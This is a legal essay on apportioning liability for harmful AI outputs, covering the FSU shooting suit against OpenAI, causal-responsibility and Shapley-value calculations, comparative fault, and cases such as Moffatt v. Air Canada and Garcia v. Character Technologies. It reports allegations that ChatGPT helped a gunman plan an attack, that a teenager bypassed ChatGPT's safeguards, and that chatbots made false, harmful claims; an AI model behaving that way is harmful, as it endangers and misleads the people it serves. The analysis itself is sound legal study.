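An American lawsuit may test how far these ideas protect a developer whose chatbot helped a violent user. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, pleaded not guilty, according to PBS News' *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, which also reports a state criminal inquiry into ChatGPT's role.

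Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued both OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026. In her *Complaint* (2026), she alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months, that it identified his guns from photographs and explained how to use them, and that he was still consulting it shortly before he opened fire. She says the conversations as a whole would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was about to hurt people. In her view, OpenAI should have built a product that ended such conversations and alerted a person who could call the police. According to CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence*, she also claims that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was a substantial factor in Chabba's death.

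OpenAI has publicly defended ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that gave factual answers available from public sources, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has argued in court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) adds that the gunman could easily have found the same information with an internet search, and that refusing all questions about guns would frustrate people with harmless reasons for asking.

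If Joshi's account is accurate, the shooting was a free, informed and deliberate act. Her case against OpenAI therefore depends on the exception, which requires her to show that the company had a duty to guard against what its user did. Suing Ikner as well does not undermine that claim, because both can be responsible, as the decorator and the thief were.

Reason's argument is a strong reply to the claim about the information ChatGPT gave. If the gunman would have learned the same things in a few minutes elsewhere, the answers were not a but-for cause of the deaths. According to the complaint, his shotgun failed to fire, so the instructions for that weapon seem to have injured nobody. But the argument does not apply to the missing alert. If someone at OpenAI had read the conversations days earlier and called the police, the police might have stopped him, even though every fact in ChatGPT's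 answers was public.

The claim about the alert has its own difficulty, because American law does not usually require people to warn others about a stranger's plans. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that therapists may have to protect someone a patient threatens. Therapists know their patients and are trained to judge such threats. Joshi says ChatGPT had months of conversations with Ikner to draw on, but in her account of them she does not say that he announced his plan outright.

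A general duty to call the police would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning an attack. A monitoring system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 45 attackers and about 500,000 innocent people. A duty to have trained staff review the most alarming conversations would be much easier to defend, since the reviewers could dismiss most of the false alarms before anyone contacted the police. Whether such a duty would have helped here depends on what the full conversations contain.

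Joshi responded to the motion to dismiss by arguing that free speech cannot protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In August 2026, a survivor of the shooting filed a separate federal lawsuit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

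## Dividing one harm into shares

When no later act relieves the earlier parties of liability, several of them may owe money for the same injury, and a court has to decide how much each should pay. It could base each party's share on how much that party contributed to the harm or on how badly it behaved, and the two methods can produce very different shares.

A simplified version of the cleaning-product case shows how different the shares can be. It leaves out the forum writers and the modifier, and the developer's model has one flaw, the false claim that the two products are safe together. The customer gets hurt if the model has this flaw and at least one of two other things is true: the shop has switched off its filter, or she has told the assistant to skip warnings, which lets the answer past the filter. All three are true here.

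As with the 2,000 forum posts, the but-for test misses causes that duplicate each other. Either the shop's missing filter or the customer's instruction would have let the answer through on its own, so only the developer's flaw is a but-for cause. A court that relied on this test alone would excuse both the shop and the customer, each because of what the other did.

### Counting the changes needed

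The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no question with a number. They ask how many other facts would have to change before a particular factor became decisive. If the smallest such number is N, the factor's degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone by switching, so N is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one supporter's vote could change the result, so N is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

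In the simplified case, the calculation goes as follows:

- **Developer:** correcting the flaw would have prevented the injury with nothing else changed, so N = 0 and the degree is 1.
- **Shop:** the filter becomes decisive only if the customer had not suppressed warnings, so N = 1 and the degree is 1/2.
- **Customer:** her instruction becomes decisive only if the filter had been on, so N = 1 and the degree is 1/2.

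These numbers add up to 2, which fits Zimmerman's view that blame is not a fixed sum. But a court cannot use them as shares of damages, because it would then order payments of $200,000 for a loss of $100,000. It could scale them down to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, though nothing in the definition justifies doing so.

Chockler and Halpern's measure matches some of people's intuitions about responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which members of a group counted triangles. The measure predicted participants' judgments of each member's responsibility better than either a simple but-for test or a model based on how far off each member's count was.

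Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, a voter whose candidate wins 1–0 and a voter whose candidate wins 100–99 both have a degree of responsibility of 1, although the second shares the result with 99 others. They concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

### Averaging over orders of arrival

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing the gains of people who work together, and it also works for losses. The method adds the parties' contributions one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, it assigns the whole harm to the party whose contribution completes it. A party's Shapley value is the average amount of harm assigned to it across all the orders.

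Three parties can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Who completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Developer, shop, customer | Shop |
| Developer, customer, shop | Customer |
| Shop, developer, customer | Developer |
| Shop, customer, developer | Developer |
| Customer, developer, shop | Developer |
| Customer, shop, developer | Developer |

The developer completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The shop and the customer each complete it once, so each has a share of 1/6. If the loss is $100,000, the developer's share is about $66,700 and the other two shares are about $16,700 each.

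Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, reach the same fractions for three firms that poison a salmon pond. The fish die if the pond receives more than 75 units of a chemical. One firm pours in 50 units and the other two pour in 30 each, so the fish die only if the first firm and at least one of the others pollute. Their general formula is

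share of party i = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum covers every group S that includes party i, where n is the number of parties, s is the size of the group, and v(S) is the harm the group would have caused without the others. With three parties, each pair has a weight of 1/6 and the full group has a weight of 1/3. Removing the developer would prevent the harm in both pairs it belongs to and in the full group, so its share is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3.

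Ferey and Dehez recommend the method to courts because it has four properties that no other rule combines. The shares add up to the whole loss. A party pays nothing if adding it to any group of the others would not change the loss. Two parties with identical effects pay the same. And if the parties caused two separate injuries, each owes the same total whether a court divides the losses together or one at a time.

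The method can also divide the combined effect of the false posts and the confident tone in the earlier invented figures. The posts added 3 percentage points without the tone and 28 with it, an average of 15.5. The tone added 1 point without the posts and 26 with them, an average of 13.5. The two averages add up to the whole increase of 29 points.

But the shares depend on how we count the parties. Suppose the developer's flaw survived only because its data team failed to filter the posts and its testing team failed to check the answers. If we count the teams separately, each has a share of 5/12, and the shop and the customer drop to 1/12 each. The developer's total rises from 2/3 to 5/6, although nobody has done anything differently.

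The calculation also grows quickly with the number of parties. Three parties form seven possible groups, but 20 form more than a million, and someone has to estimate the harm each group would have caused. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a shortcut for cases where losses spread from party to party. An investigator could hardly make these estimates for every group of the thousands of writers behind a model's training data.

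### Why neither number measures fault

Both calculations use only facts about what would have happened. If the developer had taken every reasonable care in testing its model and missed the flaw through bad luck, its degree of responsibility would still be 1 and its Shapley value 2/3. If the shop manager had switched off the filter after an employee begged her not to, neither of the shop's values would rise. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, though both matter to moral judgement.

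Chockler and Halpern add one element of fault, which is what a party knew. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0. Each has a "degree of blame" of 1/10, because as far as each knew, he had a one-in-ten chance of being the killer. A court could use the beliefs that a party ought to have had instead of its actual ones.

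Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, also consider how burdensome it would have been to act differently. In one of their examples, a committee of seven rejects a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Two members who voted no have the same beliefs, but the burden of changing her vote would have been four times as great for one as for the other. The member with the greater burden has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.073, and the other has 0.120. As with the Hand formula, an agent is more to blame for neglecting an easy precaution than a burdensome one.

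Friedenberg and Halpern's treatment of groups suits the forum writers. They first judge a group by how easily its members could have coordinated to prevent the harm, and then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake where overfishing by any ten will kill all the fish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own choice seems to make almost no difference. If the fishermen share no language, there is little blame to divide. The forum writers were strangers posting over many years and could not have coordinated. The developer, however, could have filtered their posts without anyone's agreement.

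The philosopher David Cooper doubted in 1968 that a group's responsibility can always be divided. A stew may taste delicious because of how its ingredients combine, and it makes no sense to credit 12% of the taste to the carrots. The same seems true of many AI outputs. But the customer still has medical bills, and a court can find a fair way to divide them among the parties without deciding how much of the harm each one caused.

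One way to include fault is to give the parties unequal weights. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, find this method in an English case from 2001, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, who had a leg weakened by polio, worked for the bank and tripped on its badly kept forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled with her for the whole loss of £165,953 and sued the hospital for its share, a claim lawyers call contribution.

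The court first assigned the separable loss, £53,945 from the fall, to the bank alone. It then divided the £112,008 loss from the amputation, which would not have happened without both parties' negligence. It charged 25% to the bank and 75% to the hospital because the hospital's negligence was much more responsible for that loss. In total, the bank owed about £81,947 and the hospital about £84,006. With equal weights, the bank would have owed about £28,000 more. The calculation requires weights, but the court had to choose them by judging the parties' conduct.

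### How comparative fault works

For much of the nineteenth century, an American or English victim whose own carelessness had contributed to an accident recovered nothing. Under this rule, called contributory negligence, the customer would lose her entire claim if a jury found her even 1% at fault for suppressing the warnings. Judges made exceptions, but recovery was still all or nothing. For example, a careless victim could recover everything if the defendant had had the last clear chance to avoid the accident.

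Comparative fault reduces the victim's compensation in proportion to her share of the fault. The US Congress adopted the idea for injured railway workers in 1908, and most states followed much later. *Impediments to Reasonable Tort Reform* (Best, 2007) describes an "avalanche" of change in which the number of states using contributory negligence fell from 44 to seven. *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* (Edelman, 2007) counts 46 states that had switched to comparative fault by 2007.

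In the pure form, the victim always recovers the part of her loss that was not her fault. If the customer is 60% at fault for a loss of $100,000, she recovers $40,000. In the modified form, she recovers nothing if her share is 50% or more in some states, or above 50% in others. In a state that bars recovery at 50%, a customer who is 49% at fault recovers $51,000, and one who is 50% at fault recovers nothing. Best reports that almost all scholars favoured the pure form because it treats careless victims and careless defendants alike, but most states chose the modified one.

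Juries get little help in choosing the percentages. A verdict form approved in Colorado, which Edelman reproduces, tells jurors to treat the combined negligence as 100% and asks how much belongs to each side. The American Law Institute (2000), an influential body of lawyers, judges and scholars, published a volume of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on the subject after nearly every state had adopted some kind of comparative liability. The *Restatement* lists two sets of factors:

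- the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether they were aware of the risk or indifferent to it, and whether they intended the harm
- the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm, including how indirect it was and whether the harm was of the kind that the conduct risked

In the cleaning-product case, the developer's flaw has the strongest causal connection to the injury by the two numerical measures, since the injury could not have happened without it. But the shop manager knew what the filter was for and removed it, while the developer only failed to test one subject among thousands. The customer asked for an answer without warnings, though she was trying to find out whether the mixture was safe. Suppose a jury weighs all this and finds the developer 20% at fault, the shop 60% and the customer 20%.

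A Canadian court might weigh the same facts differently. According to UBC Wiki's *Apportionment of liability*, provincial laws divide a loss by relative blameworthiness, meaning how far each party departed from the standard of care, rather than by how much each contributed to causing it. The developer could not then receive a larger share merely because the harm would not have occurred without its flaw.

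Jurors may also want to blame the AI system, which cannot pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of AI harm, including a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an assistant that deleted a company's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

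About 36% of participants gave the system some fault in at least one accident. In 71 of the 97 answers that did so, part of that fault moved to the victim, the user or both when the system was no longer an option. Much of this could come from rescaling the remaining shares to total 100%, but the victim or the user gained more fault than rescaling would explain in 26 of the 95 answers where this could be calculated. One participant first gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the system 15%, then, without the system, gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%. Under the revised shares, a victim with a $100,000 loss would recover $15,000 less than if the deployer had absorbed the system's share.

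These participants answered alone online, whereas real jurors argue with one another and hear from lawyers. The study also treated the developer and deployer as one party, on the grounds that companies can settle their shares by contract. That omits the division that matters most in the cleaning-product case, where no contract between the developer and the shop will help the customer if the shop has no money. Nguyen and colleagues mention a 2026 Colorado law that does divide fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions.

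### If one party cannot pay

Under the jury's percentages, the customer bears $20,000 of her $100,000 loss and can recover $80,000. Under several liability, she can collect only $20,000 from the developer and must collect the other $60,000 from the shop. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $80,000 from either of them. If the developer pays it all, it can claim $60,000 from the shop as contribution. As long as the developer and the shop can both pay, each ends up paying the same amount under either rule.

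The rules produce different results when the shop is insolvent. Under several liability, the customer recovers $20,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, she recovers $80,000 from the developer, whose right to contribution from the shop is worthless. A third rule divides the shop's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Since the developer and the customer are equally at fault, each bears half of the shop's $60,000, so the developer pays $50,000 and the customer bears the other $50,000.

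The neighbour's claim comes out differently because he has no share of the fault. Suppose he loses $10,000 and the jury uses the same percentages, which makes the customer one of the people who owe him money. If the shop is insolvent and the customer can pay, the two victims recover these amounts:

| Rule | Customer, from a $100,000 loss | Neighbour, from a $10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $20,000 | $4,000 |
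| Joint and several liability | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| Missing share spread over the others | $50,000 | $10,000 |

Several liability is hard to justify in the neighbour's case. Somebody has to bear the bankrupt shop's share of the loss, and it seems wrong to choose the neighbour, the only one who wasn't careless. The developer can object that its own share is only 20%, but its carelessness contributed to his entire injury. Chockler and Halpern cite a similar legal principle, that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not decrease because another also caused the injury.

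The developer's objection has more force against the customer. She was as careless as the developer, so the developer has no obvious reason to bear all of the shop's missing $60,000 while she bears none. Spreading the shop's share seems the fairest of the three rules here, because it lets the neighbour recover everything and splits the customer's shortfall between two parties equally at fault. The case against joint and several liability is even stronger when a defendant's share is tiny. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a rich defendant who is 1% at fault but must pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because a co-defendant who is 98% at fault can't pay.

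Some states therefore apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose share reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. In the cleaning-product case, this rule would leave the customer with $20,000, because the only defendant above the threshold cannot pay. The same will happen whenever a small deployer does something obviously careless with a large developer's model.

When there is a threshold, the outcome also depends on which parties are counted as one. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury found an employer 45% at fault and its employee 19%. The court added the shares because employers are legally responsible for their employees' conduct, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold. Similarly, a company that both trains and deploys a model could exceed a threshold that two separate companies would each have stayed below.

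### Whether the percentages are arbitrary

A sceptic may say that "20%, 60%, 20%" makes a guess look precise. The developer failed to test a model, the shop switched off a filter and the customer typed a careless sentence, and these faults differ in kind. Edelman, a professor of mathematics and law, illustrates the problem with a smoker who develops lung cancer after renting from a landlord who had failed to remove asbestos properly. He asks how a jury should compare packs of cigarettes with money saved on asbestos removal.

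The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives this objection some support. Participants also answered yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it had caused the harm and could have prevented it. When their answers made one party look worse than another, they gave that party at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when their answers about two parties were identical, the two shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. People seem to be much better at ranking the parties by fault than at giving each one a numerical share.

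Edelman replies that a jury can compare unlike wrongs by measuring each party against the care it owed. His absolute measure compares how much care each party failed to take, which works for two drivers who were both speeding. His relative measure compares the proportion of the required care that each party took, so the jury can compare a wrong involving cigarettes with one involving asbestos without converting them to a common unit.

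Whether fault is measured in absolute or relative terms can reverse the result. Suppose the developer should have spent $200,000 on testing but spent $160,000, and the shop should have spent $300 on its filter but spent nothing. In absolute terms, the developer underspent by $40,000 and the shop by $300, so the developer has 99% of their combined fault. In relative terms, the developer underspent by 20% and the shop by 100%. If the jury divides fault in proportion to those percentages, the developer has about 17% and the shop 83%.

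Edelman's answer depends on how the precautions work together. If one party's care can replace the other's, so that only the total matters, the absolute measure matches fault to the expected damage. If each party's care multiplies the effect of the other's, the relative measure does so. In the cleaning-product case, testing reduces the number of dangerous answers and the filter stops four out of five of those that remain. The effects therefore multiply, which favours the relative measure and a larger share for the shop.

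This reply reduces the arbitrariness but does not remove it. If the customer could have read the labels in five seconds and did not, she failed to take 100% of the care expected of her, the same as the shop. Yet a business that disables a safety filter on purpose seems more at fault than a customer who trusts its assistant. The *Restatement*'s first set of factors, which includes awareness of the risk, would let a jury correct for this, but the jury would have to use its judgement again.

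A more practical reply is that rough percentages are better than contributory negligence, under which a customer who was partly at fault would recover nothing. If reasonable juries would put her share anywhere between 10% and 30%, she recovers between $70,000 and $90,000 of her $100,000 loss. The imprecision does serious harm only near a threshold, where a few percentage points can decide whether a victim recovers anything. That is a good argument for pure comparative fault, and against making joint and several liability depend on whether a defendant's share is 50% or 51%.

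Thresholds may also lead jurors to adjust their percentages. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the blame in states where that would end her claim. The states may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that jurors were protecting victims. In Nguyen and colleagues' own experiment, participants who saw what their percentages would mean in money rarely moved a party across a threshold.

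### When nobody can identify the source

All these methods assume that we know who contributed to the harm, but often the evidence provides only probabilities. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour then catches one, there is a one-in-three chance that he would not have caught it without the insecticide. On this reasoning, the farmer should pay $100 of the neighbour's $300 loss.

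The same calculation works for a modifier. In the earlier invented trials, the assistant gave the dangerous answer 3 times in 100 with the original model and 30 times in 100 with the modifier's version. If the modifier's training prevented none of the original mistakes, there is a 90% chance that it caused any particular dangerous answer. A court that asked only whether the modifier probably caused the harm would charge it in full for every such accident, including the one in ten that would have happened anyway. If the training had raised the rate only from 3 to 5, the same court would never charge the modifier, although it would have caused two of every five accidents. Charging the modifier 90% of the damages in the first case and 40% in the second avoids both errors.

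Market-share liability applies similar reasoning to whole industries. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made it to the same formula, and years later she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. California's highest court let her sue makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made those pills. A company with 30% of the market might pay for injuries it did not cause, but over many lawsuits its payments would roughly match the harm it caused, about 30% of the total.

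Training data meets none of the conditions that make it fair to divide liability by market share. DES pills were practically identical, while one forum post about bleach may matter more to the harmful answer than a million newspaper articles. A publisher that supplied 5% of the text would owe 5% of the customer's loss even if its newspapers never mentioned cleaning products, while someone who planted a few hundred false documents would owe almost nothing. In addition, a single company's pills caused each DES injury, even if nobody knew which company's, whereas the false posts together caused the model's mistake.

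The method would suit a different AI case, in which nobody knows which company's model produced, say, a circulating leaflet with a dangerous recipe. Suppose three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, and tests show that their models give such recipes in 1%, 1% and 10% of relevant answers. Market share alone would charge the third company 20% of the loss. Weighting each company's market share by its model's rate gives about 18%, 11% and 71%, a much better estimate of which company's model probably produced the leaflet.

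A court could also make the defendants prove their shares. Hilbert suggests borrowing from Superfund, the US law on cleaning up toxic waste, under which each party that contributed to the pollution is liable unless it can show otherwise. The court could presume that the developer, the modifier and the shop all contributed to the dangerous answer, and let each use its own records to argue for a smaller share.

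A careful company must realistically be able to rebut the presumption. Schachtman Law's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities*, a lawyer's critical commentary, criticizes American courts for moving the burden of proving shares from plaintiffs to defendants and then raising the standard from a "reasonable basis" for an estimate to "reasonable certainty". Reasonable certainty would usually be impossible for AI, since even good attribution methods misidentify many training examples. A developer should be able to reduce its share with dated test results, and a modifier by comparing the model before and after its changes.

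Such a presumption would be unfair to the people who wrote the data. The man who misremembered his chemistry has no training records, so he could not show that his post made no difference. A publisher that promised to check its safety articles is in a better position, because it should have records of the checks.

Compensation funds compensate people without searching for the source of the harm. Hilbert mentions the American vaccine fund, financed by a tax on every dose, and a scheme that requires all nuclear operators to contribute to shared insurance. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. The United States also compensates people exposed to radiation if the exposure was as likely as not to have caused their illness. Hilbert sees such funds as a supplement to fault-based liability.

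A fund fits ordinary training data better than market shares or presumptions do. Suppose a court charged the customer's $100,000 loss to the 2,000 people who had posted the false claim. Each would owe an equal share of $50, and finding each person would cost far more than that. Most of them also did nothing that deserves a penalty. A fund could compensate the customer without anyone having to decide which posts mattered.

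But somebody has to decide who pays into the fund and which injuries it covers. Developers and deployers are more natural contributors than data suppliers, who often never agreed to supply anything. The vaccine fund covers a limited set of products and medical injuries, while language models can contribute to anything from a poisoning to a ruined reputation. A fund for AI would probably have to start with injuries that a hospital can confirm, such as the neighbour's. It would also need the right to reclaim the money from a shop that had switched off its filter or a developer that had never tested its model, so that careful companies wouldn't pay for careless ones.

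## How courts, statutes and contracts place liability for AI outputs

Most court rulings on harmful AI outputs so far decide whether someone can sue a particular company, not how much of the loss it should bear. When a defendant asks an American court to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the law would then give her a remedy. If the judge refuses to dismiss the case, the plaintiff may try to prove those claims, but the court has not yet found that the company did anything wrong.

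### Businesses that put AI answers before the public

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's real policy did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (Bruce Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026).

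In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of its website was accurate and another was not. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The finding of fault was final, but it does not bind other courts. The airline was the only defendant, so the tribunal did not consider whether whoever built the chatbot shared the blame.

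A German court reached a similar conclusion about Google in a judgment of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies had complained about Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results. When someone typed one company's name, Google suggested adding the German word for a scam. The AI summary then answered "yes" and described subscription traps and other dishonest practices. It had confused the publishers with unrelated firms, and none of the pages it linked to connected them.

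Google replied that it was only displaying other people's information. German courts hold a search engine responsible for a website's content only after someone has told it about an obvious violation, because it cannot check every page and the internet would be hard to use without search engines. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI summaries. Google could compare a summary with the pages it was based on, and people could still search without one. Google had also introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

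Google's lawyers added that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but held that it did not excuse a false statement. They compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without reading the article inside. They also said the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

The judgment also affects data suppliers. The judges noted that the publishers could not have sued the websites that Google's AI had drawn on, because those websites had never made the false claim. If Google had not been responsible either, the publishers would have had little protection. In the cleaning-product case, by contrast, the forum writers did make the false claim, though they could hardly have foreseen the injury.

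The ruling is an interim injunction, which orders Google to stop repeating the claims but awards no compensation. German law does not require fault for such an order, so the judges did not have to decide whether Google had been careless. They also left open whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google plans to appeal.

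Google was both the developer and the deployer of its summaries. The shop in the cleaning-product case chose to offer its assistant but had no control over how the developer trained the model, so only part of the Munich reasoning applies to it. Schneier's argument applies more fully. If the shop had hired people to answer customers' questions, it would be liable for their careless advice, and he thinks a company should not escape that liability by replacing its staff with AI.

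### Developers and the companies behind them

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a company that had built its own chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the company's app, Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*). In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims.

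The company had argued that its app was a service and the chatbot's words were protected speech. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the judge treated the app as a product because the complaint blamed the harm on defects in its design. She did not rule that every sentence a chatbot produces is a product. Hilbert quotes her as "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, which left the company free to raise the argument again.

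The distinction between design and content would matter to the customer with the cleaning products. If she complained only that the assistant's answer was false, the developer could reply that she was suing over content. She would be better off arguing that the developer had failed to test its model for dangerous chemical advice and that the shop had switched off a filter.

The judge kept Google in the case even though it did not offer the Character.AI app to the public. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, says she had sufficiently alleged that Google gave significant help in launching and sustaining the app while knowing about its dangers. The judge also let her argue that Google was liable as a component maker because it allegedly took a substantial part in building its models into the app. This reasoning would not necessarily cover a company that only rented out computers,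 or a publisher that sold its archive without knowing what the buyer would make.

In January 2026, the parties said they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether the app was defective or how to divide responsibility between Google and the company it had helped.

OpenAI faces a much larger group of lawsuits in California. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that courts have combined cases about OpenAI's GPT-4o model from several counties so that one judge in San Francisco can handle their shared questions. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of cases at 33 in December 2026. The plaintiffs mainly allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Coordinating the cases does not mean that the judge finds them convincing.

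One dispute is again whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. The families reply that they object to design choices, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate at the expense of safety.

Even if OpenAI convinces the courts that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, it could still lose the cases. The families would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless, which is harder than proving that a product was defective but far from impossible. In earlier litigation, a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products but let the negligence claims against them continue. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users.

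OpenAI has also argued that a user's breach of its terms helped cause the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, sued the company in San Francisco. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without parental consent and discussing self-harm, and that he had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

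The repeated advice to seek help is relevant evidence that the company took care. The user's breach of the terms is a much weaker defence, because a suicidal user is especially likely to break a rule against discussing suicide. If the company could foresee this, the breach does not show that its precautions were adequate.

A newer lawsuit is closer to the cleaning-product case. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs' blood vessels. Unlike the customer, he used OpenAI's own product, so OpenAI has no intermediary like the shop to blame.

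### Software vendors as agents

Plaintiffs can also use discrimination law to sue the company that supplies an AI system. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and all of them had rejected him. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

American employment law applies mainly to employers, but it also covers agents who act on their behalf. In July 2024, a federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday* refused to dismiss a job applicant's claims that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting applicants, as he alleged. She saw no reason to treat the software differently from a person doing the same work. A company that sold employers a spreadsheet would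 not be their agent, because a spreadsheet only follows the employer's instructions.

Hilbert writes that Workday was "held liable", but the 2024 ruling decided only that Mobley could continue his case. In 2025, the judge also let him notify other applicants over 40 who might want to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates.

The agency argument depends on what the deployer has delegated. The shop in the cleaning-product case delegated the job of advising customers, so the comparison with *Mobley* has some appeal. But agency matters in *Mobley* because a particular statute makes agents liable. In an ordinary injury case, the customer would still have to show that the developer was careless or supplied a defective product.

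### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to put into their own laws, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the old rules.

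The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after its release. The injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

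The directive could apply to the parties in the cleaning-product case as follows:

| Party | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Forum writers | Not liable, because they did not make a product |
| Developer | Liable as the maker of a defective component if the model made the assistant defective |
| Modifier | Liable as a manufacturer if its changes were substantial |
| Shop | Liable as a manufacturer if it had the assistant built or supplies it under its own name |
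| Customer | May receive less compensation if she was at fault |

A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of the company that built that product. The developer could use this defence if the shop had made a safe model dangerous by connecting it to a faulty database, but not here, because the model already contained the false claim.

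If the manufacturer is outside Europe, as many developers are, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business. A volunteer who posts a model online may therefore owe nothing, but a company that builds a commercial product from it can be liable for the defects.

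Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the neighbour could recover his whole loss from the developer. A victim's carelessness can reduce the claim, but a third party's cannot. A company can agree not to reclaim money from a very small firm that supplied a software component, which protects the small firm without reducing the victim's compensation.

The directive also helps injured people who lack evidence. If the neighbour presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant records. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the neighbour shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can then try to prove the opposite.

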